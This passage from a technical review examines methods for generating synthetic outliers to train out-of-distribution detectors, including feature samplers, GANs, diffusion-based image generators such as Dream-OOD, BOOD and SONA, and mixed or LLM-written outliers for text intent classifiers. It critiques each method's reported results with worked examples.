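| Stanford Dogs | 88.35% | 99.25% | 99.35% | 99.55% | 97.39% |
| MVTec | 94.86% | 80.37% | 96.50% | 95.61% | 98.71% |
| Retinopathy | 69.74% | 70.52% | 75.29% | 79.23% | 76.60% |
| Average | 84.64% | 86.21% | 91.97% | 93.47% | 91.40% |

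GCOS leads in the main results, but its five-seed average is slightly below the NCIS figure. On coloured digits and dogs, the average is also below VOS. FPR95 changes even more when averaged over five seeds. It worsens from 1.00% to 23.50% on the digits and from 0.00% to 24.00% on the dogs, but improves from 23.08% to 3.08% on MVTec. The competing methods have no five-seed averages, so they can't be ranked fairly against GCOS.

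The dog test also seems to use only about 20 OOD images. The ID test set has 100 images, and a detector with an AUROC of 50% on this test gets an area under the precision-recall curve of 83.33%, which is what random scores would give with five ID images for every OOD image. If so, misjudging one dog image would change FPR95 by five points.

Of the four tests, only those with dogs and retina images clearly measure whether the detector can identify a new class. A 7 whose colour changes from green to red is still a 7, and many users would want a classifier to recognise it.

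GCOS also changes the loss, so the main results don't isolate the sampler's effect. When Karzanov and Detyniecki combined GCOS outliers with the logistic loss from VOS, AUROC was 93.21% on coloured digits, 99.42% on dogs and 80.05% on retina images. Only the retina result is clearly better than the one in the table for VOS, which uses the same loss.

The same kind of comparison on CIFAR shows no benefit from GCOS outliers. With the logistic loss, average FPR95 was 41.63% with GCOS outliers and 36.00% with Gaussian ones for CIFAR-10, and 67.25% and 67.50% for CIFAR-100. Most of the test sets in these averages are far-OOD, but GCOS outliers also did worse when a CIFAR-10 network was tested on detecting CIFAR-100 images (56.5% against 49.0%). On ImageNet-100, the complete GCOS method was marginally better than VOS (27.6% against 28.4%).

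### Which directions work best

Karzanov and Detyniecki compared two ways to use the low-variance directions. One makes a separate outlier along each direction, and the other makes one outlier along the average of several directions. With averaging, detection improved consistently as they included more directions, which they attribute to the greater diversity of the directions.

GCOS worked best when it set aside 90% of the variance, and performance tended to decline as this threshold approached 100%, which leaves few directions for making outliers. The number of outliers per class had no clear effect. Whether the classes share a covariance matrix mattered mainly when GCOS used very few directions.

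A principal direction has no natural sign, since v and −v describe the same direction of variation equally well. Flipping some of the signs changes the average, so the average depends partly on the software that computes the directions.

### Two curved clusters

A two-dimensional example shows how the three samplers differ. The cars form a thin arch, the upper half of a circle with radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The trucks form a thin cup, the lower half of a circle of the same size centered at (1, 0.5). The shapes interlock, with the left tip of the cup inside the arch and the right tip of the arch inside the cup.

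NPOS would place most of its outliers around the four tips, because a feature at a tip has neighbours on only one side and its k-th neighbour is therefore farther away. The top of the arch and the bottom of the cup would get few or no outliers.

HamOS would start at the midpoint of the two class averages, about (0.5, 0.25). This point is in the gap between the curves, 0.44 from each. The chain would then spread along the gap and into the open space around it. It would cover the largest area, but nothing directs it to the outer side of either curve.

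GCOS would start at the average of the cars, about (0, 0.64), which is in the hollow of the arch. The cars vary least in the vertical direction, with a variance of about 0.095. The 95th and 99th percentiles of their scores are about 5.3 and 6.1, which gives steps between 0.71 and 0.76. Steps upward place outliers just above the top of the arch, where NPOS leaves a gap, but steps downward place them at a height of about −0.1, less than 0.2 from the trucks. GCOS checks only the distance from the cars, so it would train the network to reject points that look almost like trucks.

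Such collisions should be less common in real feature spaces, which have far more room. But the average of a curved class can lie outside the class however many dimensions the space has.

The newer *VMF-GOS* (2026) models features on a sphere with the von Mises-Fisher distribution, whose density depends only on the angle to an average direction, and samples outliers from a ring where this density is low. The method is for long-tailed data, in which some classes have very few examples, and is meant to replace the large collected outlier sets that the leading methods for such data use. Its round shape suits rare classes because it is simpler and needs less data to fit, with only a direction and a single number for the spread to estimate. It would fit the arch badly, though, because the tips are 1.19 from the average of the cars and the top is only 0.36 away, so a ring wide enough to clear the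 tips would pass far above the top.

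## Generating outlier images

Unlike synthetic feature vectors, outlier images pass through the whole network, so the loss on them can train every layer. People can also check whether an image shows a particular object, such as a car. But most possible arrangements of pixels are noise, which makes poor outliers, so most methods use a generator trained on real images or change only part of a real image.

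### A generator trained together with the classifier

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a classifier together with a GAN, which has two parts. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. In an ordinary GAN, the generator learns to imitate the training images. Lee and colleagues wanted images just outside the training data, so they used this joint objective:

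cross-entropy on ID images + β × KL on generated images + average of log D(real) + average of log(1 − D(generated))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between equal class probabilities and the classifier's output. It is the uniform loss minus log K, so it is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability. Training adjusts the classifier and the generator to lower the sum, and the discriminator to raise it. The terms have these effects:

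- The cross-entropy trains the classifier to recognise the known classes.
- The KL term makes the classifier less confident on generated images. It also pulls the generator towards images on which the classifier is already unsure.
- The two terms with D train the discriminator to separate real from generated images, and pull the generator towards images that look real.

The table shows three invented images for a three-class problem with β = 1, where the generator's loss is the KL term plus log(1 − D). This loss is lowest for images at the edge of the data.

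| Generated image | KL | D | Generator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing car | 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| Noise | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Object slightly unlike every known class | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.26 |

The object between the car and the noise has the lowest loss. The discriminator classifies the car as real, but the car's confident label raises its loss. The noise gets no confident label, but its loss is also higher because the discriminator easily identifies it as generated.

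This assumes that the classifier is unsure about everything outside its classes. At the start of training, it is mostly unsure about inputs between two classes and may be very confident about those on the outer side of a class. The KL term could then pull the generator into the gaps between classes and away from the outer edges.

Lee and colleagues update the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn. Their argument that the procedure must converge doesn't hold, because it relies on the objective steadily falling, and the discriminator's updates are meant to raise it.

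### Outliers near the data in two dimensions

The GAN is meant to produce outliers close to the training data. Lee and colleagues illustrate why with two classes of points, each drawn from a Gaussian, and a network with two hidden layers of 500 units. They trained the network twice with the KL term and 100 outliers, drawn once from a 100-by-100 square and once from a 40-by-40 square. Both squares excluded the area of the known classes.

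The network remained overconfident near the two classes when its training outliers came from the large square. With outliers from the small square, it was confident only on the classes and unsure everywhere else, even in the parts of the large square where it had seen no outliers. Much of the difference comes from the density of the outliers, which is about one per 100 square units in the large square and one per 16 in the small one. Lee and colleagues expect that more outliers would also fix the problem in the large square, but the number needed to fill a space of images would be enormous.

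They conclude that low confidence near the data may spread to the whole space outside it. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this with a similar network and two Gaussian classes centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They placed the training outliers close around the classes and tested the network on points from across the large square. It was highly confident on many points far from the data. When they instead drew the training outliers from the whole square, the network separated known and unknown points well.

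Training on outliers near the data can leave a ReLU network confident far away, because the gap between its logits grows with distance, as Hein and colleagues described. Suppose that on the outer side of one class, at a distance x from the origin, the gap between the two logits is 0.1 × (x − 13). An outlier at x = 14 then gets a top probability of 52.5%, which nearly satisfies the uniform loss, but a point at x = 50 gets 97.6%. Confidence would stay low at every distance only if both logits had exactly the same slope, which nearby outliers do little to enforce.

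An extra class for outliers has an easier condition to meet, because distant points will fall into it if its logit grows faster than the others. In the experiment by Vernekar and colleagues, a network with such a class classified the distant points as outliers, although they can't prove that training will always produce this result. Lee and colleagues had found that an extra class worked worse than the uniform loss, but their outliers in that test were real images of another kind rather than points around the edge of the data.

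So the two-dimensional examples support placing outliers near the data when there are few of them, but not the stronger claim that training on nearby outliers is enough to detect all the others. The problem may be smaller for images because pixel values are bounded. Lee and colleagues also show only one picture per case and give no error rates.

### How well the GAN worked

Lee and colleagues measured the share of OOD images a detector rejects when it accepts 95% of ID images. The table takes their results for the maximum softmax probability score and converts them to FPR95.

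| Training data | OOD images | FPR95, ordinary training | FPR95, with GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 9.9% |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN (scenes) | 53.7% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.4% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 86.0% | 60.9% |

The gains are large for house numbers (SVHN) and moderate for CIFAR-10, and classification accuracy didn't drop. But the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was a weak baseline, since it classified only 80% of test images correctly and its AUROC against LSUN was 40.7%, worse than chance. Lee and colleagues also tuned the settings with 1,000 images from each OOD set.

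The GAN method performed poorly when Du, Sun and colleagues later trained it alongside their own Dream-OOD. Its average FPR95 was 87.36% on CIFAR-100 and 85.42% on ImageNet-100, compared with 80.15% and 48.08% for maximum softmax probability without any outliers. Accuracy fell by more than eight points on both datasets. Hendrycks and colleagues also had poor results with GAN images.

One likely cause is that the generated images are too similar to one another. Lee and colleagues showed in a two-dimensional example that their generator places points all around the data. Vernekar and colleagues point out that the classifier in that example was already trained on outliers close to the data, so it could guide the generator to the right places. In practice, the generator has to find those places. When Vernekar and colleagues trained both the classifier and the generator from scratch, the generated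 points were close to the data but covered only part of its edge, even after much tuning.

The objective doesn't reward the generator for covering the whole edge, so a generator that always returns the same unfamiliar-looking object can have a low loss, at least until the discriminator learns to recognise it. Lee and colleagues tried adding a penalty on the similarity between generated images. For CIFAR-10, it lowered FPR95 from 65.0% to 55.2% on Tiny ImageNet and from 60.9% to 50.9% on LSUN, but raised it from 74.6% to 86.8% on house numbers. They left the penalty out of the main method because it made training more complicated and its benefit was uncertain.

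Another way to get varied outliers is to make each one from a different training image. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. For MNIST's handwritten digits, it used eight numbers. They generated two kinds of outlier:

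- They added a small change to a training image in a direction that the autoencoder cannot produce by varying the eight numbers.
- They chose eight numbers at the edge of those used for a digit and let the autoencoder turn them into an image.

The classifier has an extra class trained on both kinds of outlier. For a network trained on digits and tested on handwritten letters, FPR95 was 1.6%, compared with 31.0% for the GAN method. The method also changed the loss and the score, so the outliers may not account for all of the improvement.

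The outliers with small changes are also questionable. The change has a total length of at most 1, spread over 784 pixels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical pixel changes by no more than 0.036. A person would still see the same digit. Training on such images as outliers could teach the network to reject slightly noisy digits.

### Dream-OOD: decoding unlikely points with a diffusion model

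Diffusion models made it possible to generate realistic outliers without training a generator for each dataset. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to images. To make an image, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a vector representation of the prompt, called an embedding, guides these steps.

It is hard to describe suitable outliers in words, because nobody knows in advance what they should look like. Du, Sun and colleagues therefore change the embedding directly. Dream-OOD works as follows:

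1. Take the embedding of each class name from Stable Diffusion's text encoder.
2. Train an image encoder so that each training image's vector points in a similar direction to the embedding of its class name and away from those of the other classes.
3. Apply the NPOS sampler, which adds Gaussian noise to vectors at the edge of a class.
4. Scale the resulting vector to the length of the original name's embedding and put it in place of the name in a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a [class]".
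5. Let Stable Diffusion generate an image from the altered prompt.

NPOS trains directly on a synthetic outlier vector, while Dream-OOD turns the vector into an image and passes it through the classifier like any other image. The training loss is the logistic energy loss from VOS.

The amount of noise controls how unfamiliar the images are. With more noise, images generated from "jellyfish" or "ladybug" gradually turn into something else. A noise variance of 0.03 worked best on ImageNet-100, and 0.2 produced images so different that they helped less.

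Although 0.03 looks small, the noise changes each vector substantially because the vectors have 768 dimensions and a length of one. Noise with a variance of 0.03 has a typical length of 4.8, so it would turn a vector by about 78 degrees. If 0.03 is instead the standard deviation in the implementation, the turn is about 40 degrees, which is still a large change.

However, the outlier images may still look much like the known classes. Du, Sun and colleagues use the same method to make extra training images for the known classes, starting from typical examples and adding less noise. With a noise variance of 0.01, these images raised ImageNet-100 accuracy from 87.28% to 88.46%. With 0.03, the setting they use for outliers, accuracy was 87.28%, the same as without extra images. If most of these images no longer showed their original class, training on them with the original labels should have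 lowered accuracy. The outliers start from less typical examples, but some of them probably still show a known class.

### Other ways to choose the embedding

The choice of embedding makes a noticeable difference. Du, Sun and colleagues generated the same number of images in four other ways and trained CIFAR-100 classifiers on them.

| Source of the embedding | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Class name plus Gaussian noise | 45.33% | 88.83% |
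| Class name plus noise trained to move away from the known classes | 48.05% | 87.72% |
| Midpoint between two class names | 43.36% | 87.09% |
| Names of other classes | 49.89% | 85.87% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.31% | 90.15% |

Generating images from the names of other classes worked worst, although it produces pictures of real objects that a person might choose as outliers. Such objects are often easy to distinguish from the known classes, while Dream-OOD is designed to generate outliers near the edge of those classes.

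The midpoint results are harder to explain because most of the images still show one of the known classes rather than a mixture, as Du, Sun and colleagues found when they inspected them. Training on such images as outliers should be harmful, yet FPR95 was far below the 80.19% obtained with the energy score and no outliers. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise generated images, whatever they show.

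On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD had an average FPR95 of 38.76%, compared with 44.00% for NPOS and 49.02% for VOS. But ReAct, a post-hoc method that caps large feature values, reached 41.17% without using synthetic outliers. Du, Sun and colleagues highlight Dream-OOD's 20-point lead over NPOS on scene photographs from Places, but its lead over ReAct there was only about five points.

Dream-OOD was also poor at detecting textures on ImageNet-100, with an FPR95 of 53.99%, compared with 8.98% for NPOS and 12.92% for nearest-neighbour distance. Realistic outliers are therefore not better for every kind of OOD input. Pictures generated from a prompt for "a photo of" something mostly show objects, which may be why they are less useful for detecting surfaces and patterns.

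### BOOD: pushing a feature across a class boundary

Dream-OOD looks for places with few training examples, but these are not necessarily near the boundaries between classes. *BOOD* finds those boundaries with the gradient of the classification loss, which shows how to change a feature vector to make its correct class less likely. It uses nearly the same image encoder as Dream-OOD, and the same version of Stable Diffusion. The steps are:

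1. Change each training image's vector by 0.015 in every dimension, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
2. Repeat until the predicted class changes, for at most 100 steps, and count the steps.
3. Keep the 5% of vectors that needed the fewest steps.
4. Push these across the boundary in the same way, then take two more steps.
5. Generate images from the results.

BOOD uses the number of steps to estimate the distance to the boundary. If one car changes to "truck" after 3 steps and another after 40, BOOD would keep the first, which might be a pickup, and discard the second. The two additional steps are meant to move the vector far enough from its original class.

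BOOD's steps are large relative to the vectors they move. A change of 0.015 in each of 768 dimensions gives a step of length 0.42, while the vectors have a length of one in the encoder's training loss. Two steps in the same direction move a vector by 0.83. The method therefore finds which side of the boundary a vector is on, but doesn't place it at a precise distance from the boundary.

The reported results on CIFAR-100 are striking. The table compares them with Dream-OOD's.

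| ID data and OOD test images | FPR95, Dream-OOD | FPR95, BOOD | AUROC, Dream-OOD | AUROC, BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100; house numbers, scenes and textures | 40.31% | 10.67% | 90.15% | 97.42% |
| ImageNet-100; plants, scenes and textures | 38.76% | 35.37% | 92.02% | 92.44% |
| ImageNet-100; near-OOD objects | 67.19% | 64.93% | 82.14% | 85.32% |

On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell by almost 30 points. It ranged from 10.67% to 11.23% across three sizes of ResNet, so the result doesn't depend on one particular network. Classification accuracy was 78.03%, about a point below Dream-OOD's.

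The improvement is much smaller on ImageNet-100, where FPR95 fell by 3.4 points on average and by 2.3 on near-OOD images, which outliers at class boundaries should especially help detect. AUROC on near-OOD images rose by a more encouraging 3.2 points, but almost all of that gain came from one of the two test sets. The CIFAR-100 tests include no near-OOD images, so BOOD's best-known result is little evidence of how well it detects objects that resemble the known classes.

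The results for competing methods in *BOOD* are identical to those published with Dream-OOD, which suggests they were copied rather than rerun. The encoders also used different temperatures, a setting that affects how tightly the classes cluster. These differences seem too minor to explain 30 points, but a side-by-side rerun would be stronger evidence.

### Why crossing a boundary may not lead outside the classes

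A classifier assigns every vector to one of its known classes, so it labels a vector just outside the "car" boundary as another known class, such as "truck". BOOD nevertheless treats that vector as representing something unknown.

A sample pushed across a class boundary may still look like a known object if there is little or no space between the classes. Suppose that cars lie between −2 and 2 on a line, trucks lie between 8 and 12, and the boundary is at 5. A car pushed to 5.5 lands in an empty gap and may produce a strange vehicle. If the trucks instead lie between 2 and 6, the boundary is at 2 and there is no gap. A car pushed to 2.5 would then be a truck, and training would penalise the classifier for recognising it.

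The results in *BOOD* show that this can happen. Among values from zero to five, two additional steps gave the best detection. With more steps, the generated images gradually changed into other classes or stopped resembling any of them. *BOOD* notes that too many steps may lead back into an ID region, and that the encoder may misclassify unfamiliar vectors, in which case the change of label doesn't show where the boundary is.

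The same problem can affect the selection of vectors. If the encoder already misclassifies a training image, the number of steps is zero. Unless the implementation removes such images, it selects them first, even though some may be mislabeled but ordinary examples of another known class.

Several variations tested on CIFAR-100 help to show how much the boundary matters.

| Vectors used for the outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
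|---|---|---|
| Vectors near a boundary, unchanged | 99.61% | 7.83% |
| Random vectors, pushed across a boundary | 44.26% | 89.79% |
| Vectors moved away from their class average | 40.51% | 91.63% |
| Vectors with Gaussian noise added | 18.99% | 95.04% |
| Vectors near a boundary, pushed across it | 10.67% | 97.42% |

Without any push, the generated images presumably still show the known classes. The detector then learns to reject real ID images and gets nearly every comparison wrong. This makes it more puzzling that midpoints between class names worked well in Dream-OOD's tests, since most of those images showed known classes too.

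Gaussian noise isn't directed toward a boundary, yet it gave an FPR95 of 18.99%. If that test used the same selected vectors, as seems likely, crossing the boundary accounts for about eight of the 30 points that separate BOOD from Dream-OOD. Starting near a boundary seems to matter more than crossing it. Random vectors pushed across a boundary did much worse, perhaps because they had to be moved further and ended up in less useful places.

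BOOD also never searches for outliers on the outer side of a class, where there is no neighbouring class to cross into. An animal that resembles a horse but no other known class could lie there. BOOD therefore resembles the GAN that covered only part of the edge, though its images still seem varied enough to work well. The reported memory use corresponds to about 2,500 vectors for 100,000 images, so Stable Diffusion must generate around 40 images from each vector, starting from different noise each time.

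### NCIS: using the diffusion model's own embeddings

Dream-OOD and BOOD both rely on an image encoder that is separate from the diffusion model. In *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) object that nothing ensures the encoder and the diffusion model agree. For example, Stable Diffusion may not produce a car from a vector that the encoder places among the cars, and may still produce one from a vector outside them.

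Their method, NCIS, uses the diffusion model to compute the embeddings. For each training image, it starts with the embedding of the class name and adjusts it so that the diffusion model better predicts the noise added to that image. It makes only three adjustments, which keeps the result close to the class name. The resulting embeddings show which prompts lead to images like the training data.

NCIS also allows the embeddings of a class to lie along a curve. It learns a reversible transformation that makes some coordinates close to zero for every member of a class. Suppose the embeddings of a class are (1, 1), (4, 2) and (9, 3), so the first coordinate is always the square of the second. Subtracting that square from the first coordinate gives (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). A Gaussian fits these straightened points much better than the original ones. Reversing the transformation turns an unlikely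 draw from this Gaussian, such as (0.5, 2), into (4.5, 2), a point close to the original curve but not on it.

The transformation preserves volume, so it can't make the coordinates small by shrinking the whole space. NCIS and GCOS share the same basic idea, but GCOS uses straight directions. A setting in the Gaussian controls how far the outliers lie from the class.

Doorenbos and colleagues report better detection than earlier methods on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, and both changes contributed to the improvement. They also found that outlier synthesis favours detection by simple image statistics instead of content, and that suitable data augmentation can reduce this bias. Their criticism of Dream-OOD is partly overstated. They write that it fits a round Gaussian to each class, but only its encoder's loss encourages round clusters, and its sampler uses nearest neighbours.

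### SONA: keeping the background and changing the object

An outlier can also be made from a training photograph. If a picture of a gazelle in grass is changed to show an unfamiliar animal in the same grass, the classifier can't use the background to tell the two pictures apart. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), who present their method SONA in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the object the semantic part of the image and the rest the nuisance part.

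SONA adds noise to a training image up to a randomly chosen stage, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. Normally, the picture would return almost unchanged after a little noise, and both the object and the background would change after a lot, so SONA treats different regions of the image differently.

To find the regions, it compares the diffusion model's noise prediction with and without the class name. A large difference means that the name matters for that part of the image, and a small difference means that it doesn't. At each step, SONA then makes three changes to the prediction:

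- In the regions that depend most on the original name, it pushes the image away from that name.
- In the regions that depend least on it, it preserves the original content.
- In the regions that depend most on a new name, it adds content for that name, except where this would overwrite the preserved background.

In one example, a barn becomes an airliner in similar surroundings. The starting stage varies, so some outliers keep more of the original than others. Training uses the uniform loss and another loss that reduces the information shared between the features of each outlier and those of its original image. The printed uniform loss lacks a logarithm, so it would have no effect on training: the class probabilities add up to one, which makes the loss always −1/K.

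Yoon and colleagues tested SONA with ImageNet-200 as the in-distribution data and two near-OOD sets. SONA's average near-OOD AUROC over five random seeds was 88.4%, compared with 83.34% for maximum softmax probability without outliers, 82.51% for VOS and 84.84% for outlier exposure. This is one of the clearest near-OOD gains from any image generator, but SONA also uses an additional loss, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the generated images.

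They describe the method as needing no additional dataset, but it does need Stable Diffusion and a list of new class names, which they took from the 800 ImageNet classes outside the known 200. Using the names of other classes had worked worst in Dream-OOD's comparison. A new object may be more useful against a familiar background, because the classifier then can't rely on the scene.

### Disturbing the pixels that identify a class

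Regmi's 2026 method, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, disturbs the pixels that carry evidence for the class and keeps the background, without needing to replace one object with another. For example, a picture of a car on a road becomes a picture of a road without a recognisable car.

Such outliers target two difficult cases. One is a spurious correlation, where something other than the object predicts the class. If nearly all cars in the training data are on roads, a classifier may label an empty road "car". Training on an outlier with a road but no car counteracts this. The other case is fine-grained classification, where the known and unknown classes differ only in small details. If beak shape distinguishes two bird species, disturbing the beak in an image produces an otherwise familiar bird that is much closer to an unknown species than a random photograph is.

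The approach depends on disturbing the right pixels. If a classifier uses the road to recognise cars, a map of the pixels it relies on may highlight the road as well as the car, and the method would then disturb background it was supposed to keep. Disturbing too few pixels is also risky, because the image would still show a car.

### Painting unfamiliar objects into street scenes

For object detection, an outlier only has to fill part of a picture. Ilyas and colleagues (2026), discussed in the comparison with collected outliers, use this by painting unusual objects into street photographs. The rest of the street can stay the same, so a detector must rely on the object to find a difference. A generated picture of an animal on a plain background would be much easier to detect.

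The design also puts familiar and unfamiliar objects in the same picture, so the detector can learn to keep recognising the cars while treating the painted animal as unknown. This works only if the cars remain genuine, so Ilyas and colleagues restore the original regions after painting.

A quarter of the outliers gave most of the improvement, so the surroundings and realistic placement may matter more than a very large number of examples, although the experiment varied only the number. The painted areas could contain small traces of the generator, and a detector that learned to find those traces would miss a real moose.

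## Generating outliers for text classifiers

Methods that turn an image into an outlier by changing its pixels have no direct counterpart in text, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. For example, no word is halfway between "card" and "loan". The effect of an edit is also hard to predict. In an example from *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024), GPT-4 was asked to negate an airline customer's question, "are there restrictions for carry-ons on Delta". It changed the wording to "are there no restrictions", which is still a question about carry-on rules and so can't serve as an outlier.

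Topic and style can also differ independently. A chat message asking for a recipe differs from a banking request in topic, while a bank's terms and conditions differ mainly in style. In *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, Xu, Ren and Jia (2022) want outliers that belong to a new class but otherwise look like the training data. Sentences from an unrelated dataset usually look too different, and edited or recombined training sentences may not belong to a new class.

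### Mixing the features of two sentences

One solution is to leave the words alone and work with features, which can change gradually. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, do this for intent detection, which classifies requests to a dialogue system by what the user wants. A request that fits none of the known intents is out of scope. Their method works as follows:

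1. Use BERT, a pretrained language network, to turn each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. Pick two sentences from different known classes, with vectors h_a and h_b, and a random number θ between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the outlier θ × h_a + (1 − θ) × h_b.
4. Add real sentences from public collections of questions and reviews as easy outliers.
5. Train a classifier with an extra class for both kinds of outlier.

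Each batch contains about four mixtures and one public sentence for every known request. At test time, the classifier labels a request out of scope if the extra class gets the highest probability, so there is no threshold to choose.

Suppose that a request to change a PIN has the features (4, 0) and a report of a lost card has (0, 4). With θ = 0.5, the mixture is (2, 2), far from both. With θ = 0.95, it is (3.8, 0.2), almost the same as the PIN request. If θ is uniform, one known sentence has a weight of at least 95% in a tenth of all mixtures. Zhan and colleagues consider such mixtures useful because they are hard to classify, but some may be known requests with the wrong label. All mixtures also lie on straight lines between known classes, so none covers the outer side of a class.

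Zhan and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including CLINC150, which has 150 intents from ten domains, and Banking, which has 77 from one. They trained on a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents and treated the rest as unknown, so many of the unknown requests were close to known ones. The table shows accuracy on CLINC150 over all test requests, with all unknown requests counted as a single class. The baseline is an ordinary classifier combined with the local outlier factor, which flags feature vectors in sparser regions than their neighbours.

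| Known intents | Baseline | Mixtures only | Public sentences only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76.50% | 81.96% | 37.55% | 88.44% |
| 50% | 82.47% | 83.12% | 48.62% | 88.33% |
| 75% | 86.26% | 84.16% | 69.61% | 88.08% |

The mixtures help much more than the public sentences, but on their own they clearly beat the baseline only when few intents are known, and they do worse when three quarters are known. The full method's lead therefore also depends on real outliers, which the baseline didn't have.

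Recognition of the known intents was almost unchanged on CLINC150 and improved on Banking. Zhan and colleagues measured it with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the known classes. With 75% of intents known, the score was 89.46% on CLINC150, compared with 89.61% for the baseline, and 87.47% on Banking, compared with 84.78%. The F1 score for unknown requests on Banking was only 60.71%, compared with 56.90% for the baseline.

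The number of mixtures made little difference over a wide range, but accuracy fell sharply with 5,000 mixtures for every 100 known requests. Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures fall inside known classes. All examples also count equally in the loss, so at that ratio the mixtures outweigh the known requests fifty to one.

### Outliers written by a language model

A language model can write whole sentences that people can read and check. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, use Llama 3 70B in this way:

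1. For near-OOD text, show the model some ID examples and ask for texts of a related but different kind.
2. For far-OOD text, first ask for a few examples of the new kind, then use them as models for many more.
3. Remove invalid, repetitive, very short and very long texts.
4. Train a classifier with an extra class for the generated texts.

They fine-tuned Llama-2 13B on two ID datasets. Civil Comments contains toxic and harmless comments from news sites, and the part of BeaverTails they used contains safe exchanges and exchanges about unethical but non-violent behaviour. The table compares FPR95 for the energy score without outliers, for training with generated outliers, and for training with real outliers from the same dataset as the test texts. Without outliers, ID accuracy was 92.04% on Civil Comments and 83.54% on BeaverTails.

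| ID data and OOD test texts | Energy | Generated outliers | Real outliers | ID accuracy, generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments; maths problems | 96.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 92.97% |
| Civil Comments; Python problems | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 93.50% |
| Civil Comments; film reviews | 70.35% | 10.16% | 0.06% | 89.95% |
| Civil Comments; toxic and harmless texts about minorities | 84.89% | 12.66% | 4.79% | 89.26% |
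| BeaverTails; maths problems | 47.38% | 0.00% | 0.23% | 82.00% |
| BeaverTails; Python problems | 34.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 81.60% |
| BeaverTails; sexual content, drugs and weapons | 92.50% | 55.78% | 22.00% | 68.91% |
| BeaverTails; discrimination and hate speech | 92.94% | 66.38% | 50.56% | 79.79% |

Generated outliers worked far better than the energy score in every test, but on BeaverTails more than half of the near-OOD texts were still classified as ID. In one of the BeaverTails tests, accuracy on the known classes also fell by almost 15 points. A separate binary detector avoids this loss because the original classifier still makes the class predictions. On Civil Comments, such a detector kept accuracy at 92.04% and had an FPR95 of 8.13% on film reviews and 14.47% on texts about minorities.

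Abbas and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each test set, so these perfect scores show only that a language model can imitate a known kind of outlier. The prompt for maths problems, for example, asks for the final answer after four hash signs, which is how answers appear in the test set. However, a detector trained on imitations of the minority texts and the maths problems also had an FPR95 of zero on Python problems, a kind of outlier that its training data did not imitate.

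In a stricter test, Xu and colleagues removed some classes from the training data, then prompted GPT-3 to extend the list of remaining class names. They deleted any new name that matched a removed class. A smaller model, GPT-J, generated 100,000 examples for the other new names, with one training example per known class as a guide to style. Averaged over four datasets, AUROC was 71.1% without outliers, 74.1% with Wikipedia text, 79.4% with the generated examples and 88.0% with real examples of the removed classes. Accuracy on the known classes fell by less than 0.2 points.

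### Filtering requests to a banking assistant

Suppose that a banking assistant knows three intents: reporting a lost card, changing a PIN and checking a balance. A language model asked for other requests might write these:

- "How long should I boil an egg?"
- "Can my brother withdraw money from my account while I'm abroad?"
- "I think I left my debit card on the bus."

The egg question is an easy outlier, which the classifier may already reject. The question about the brother is more useful, because it resembles a balance request but needs a different answer. Li, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, found that classifiers miss such close outliers more often than ordinary ones, and that training on them improves detection of both. The request about the bus is a mistake because it reports a lost card, though the model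 may have written it for a new class called "travel problems".

Such mistakes are common. When Xu and colleagues checked generated news articles by hand, 50.5% belonged to a known class and only 41% to a new one. People also make this mistake, though less often. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), which introduced CLINC150, only about 69% of the requests that crowd workers wrote to be out of scope were out of scope.

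A filter can first check the class names. Xu and colleagues use a thesaurus to remove new names that are synonyms of known ones. This would catch "missing card" but not "travel problems", so the filter also has to check the sentences.

When the current classifier confidently assigns a sentence to a known class, the sentence should only be marked for a closer look, not discarded automatically. If the classifier gives the bus request 95% for "lost card" and the brother question 90% for "check balance", a cutoff of 85% removes both, even though the brother question is useful because the classifier misclassifies it.

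A second language model can do that closer check by comparing each request with a description of every intent and selecting the one that covers it, if any. It should assign the bus request to "lost card" and the other two to no intent. We can then delete the bus request or add it to the training data with its correct label.

In *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a language model with such descriptions marked 891 of 1,000 out-of-scope requests in CLINC150 as out of scope, but also 96 of 4,500 requests from known classes. If half of 1,000 generated sentences belonged to known classes, a filter with these error rates would keep about 446 real outliers and 11 false ones, reducing the share of false outliers from 50% to about 2%. Generated sentences that belong to known classes may be harder to spot than ordinary requests, though, so people should still check a sample.

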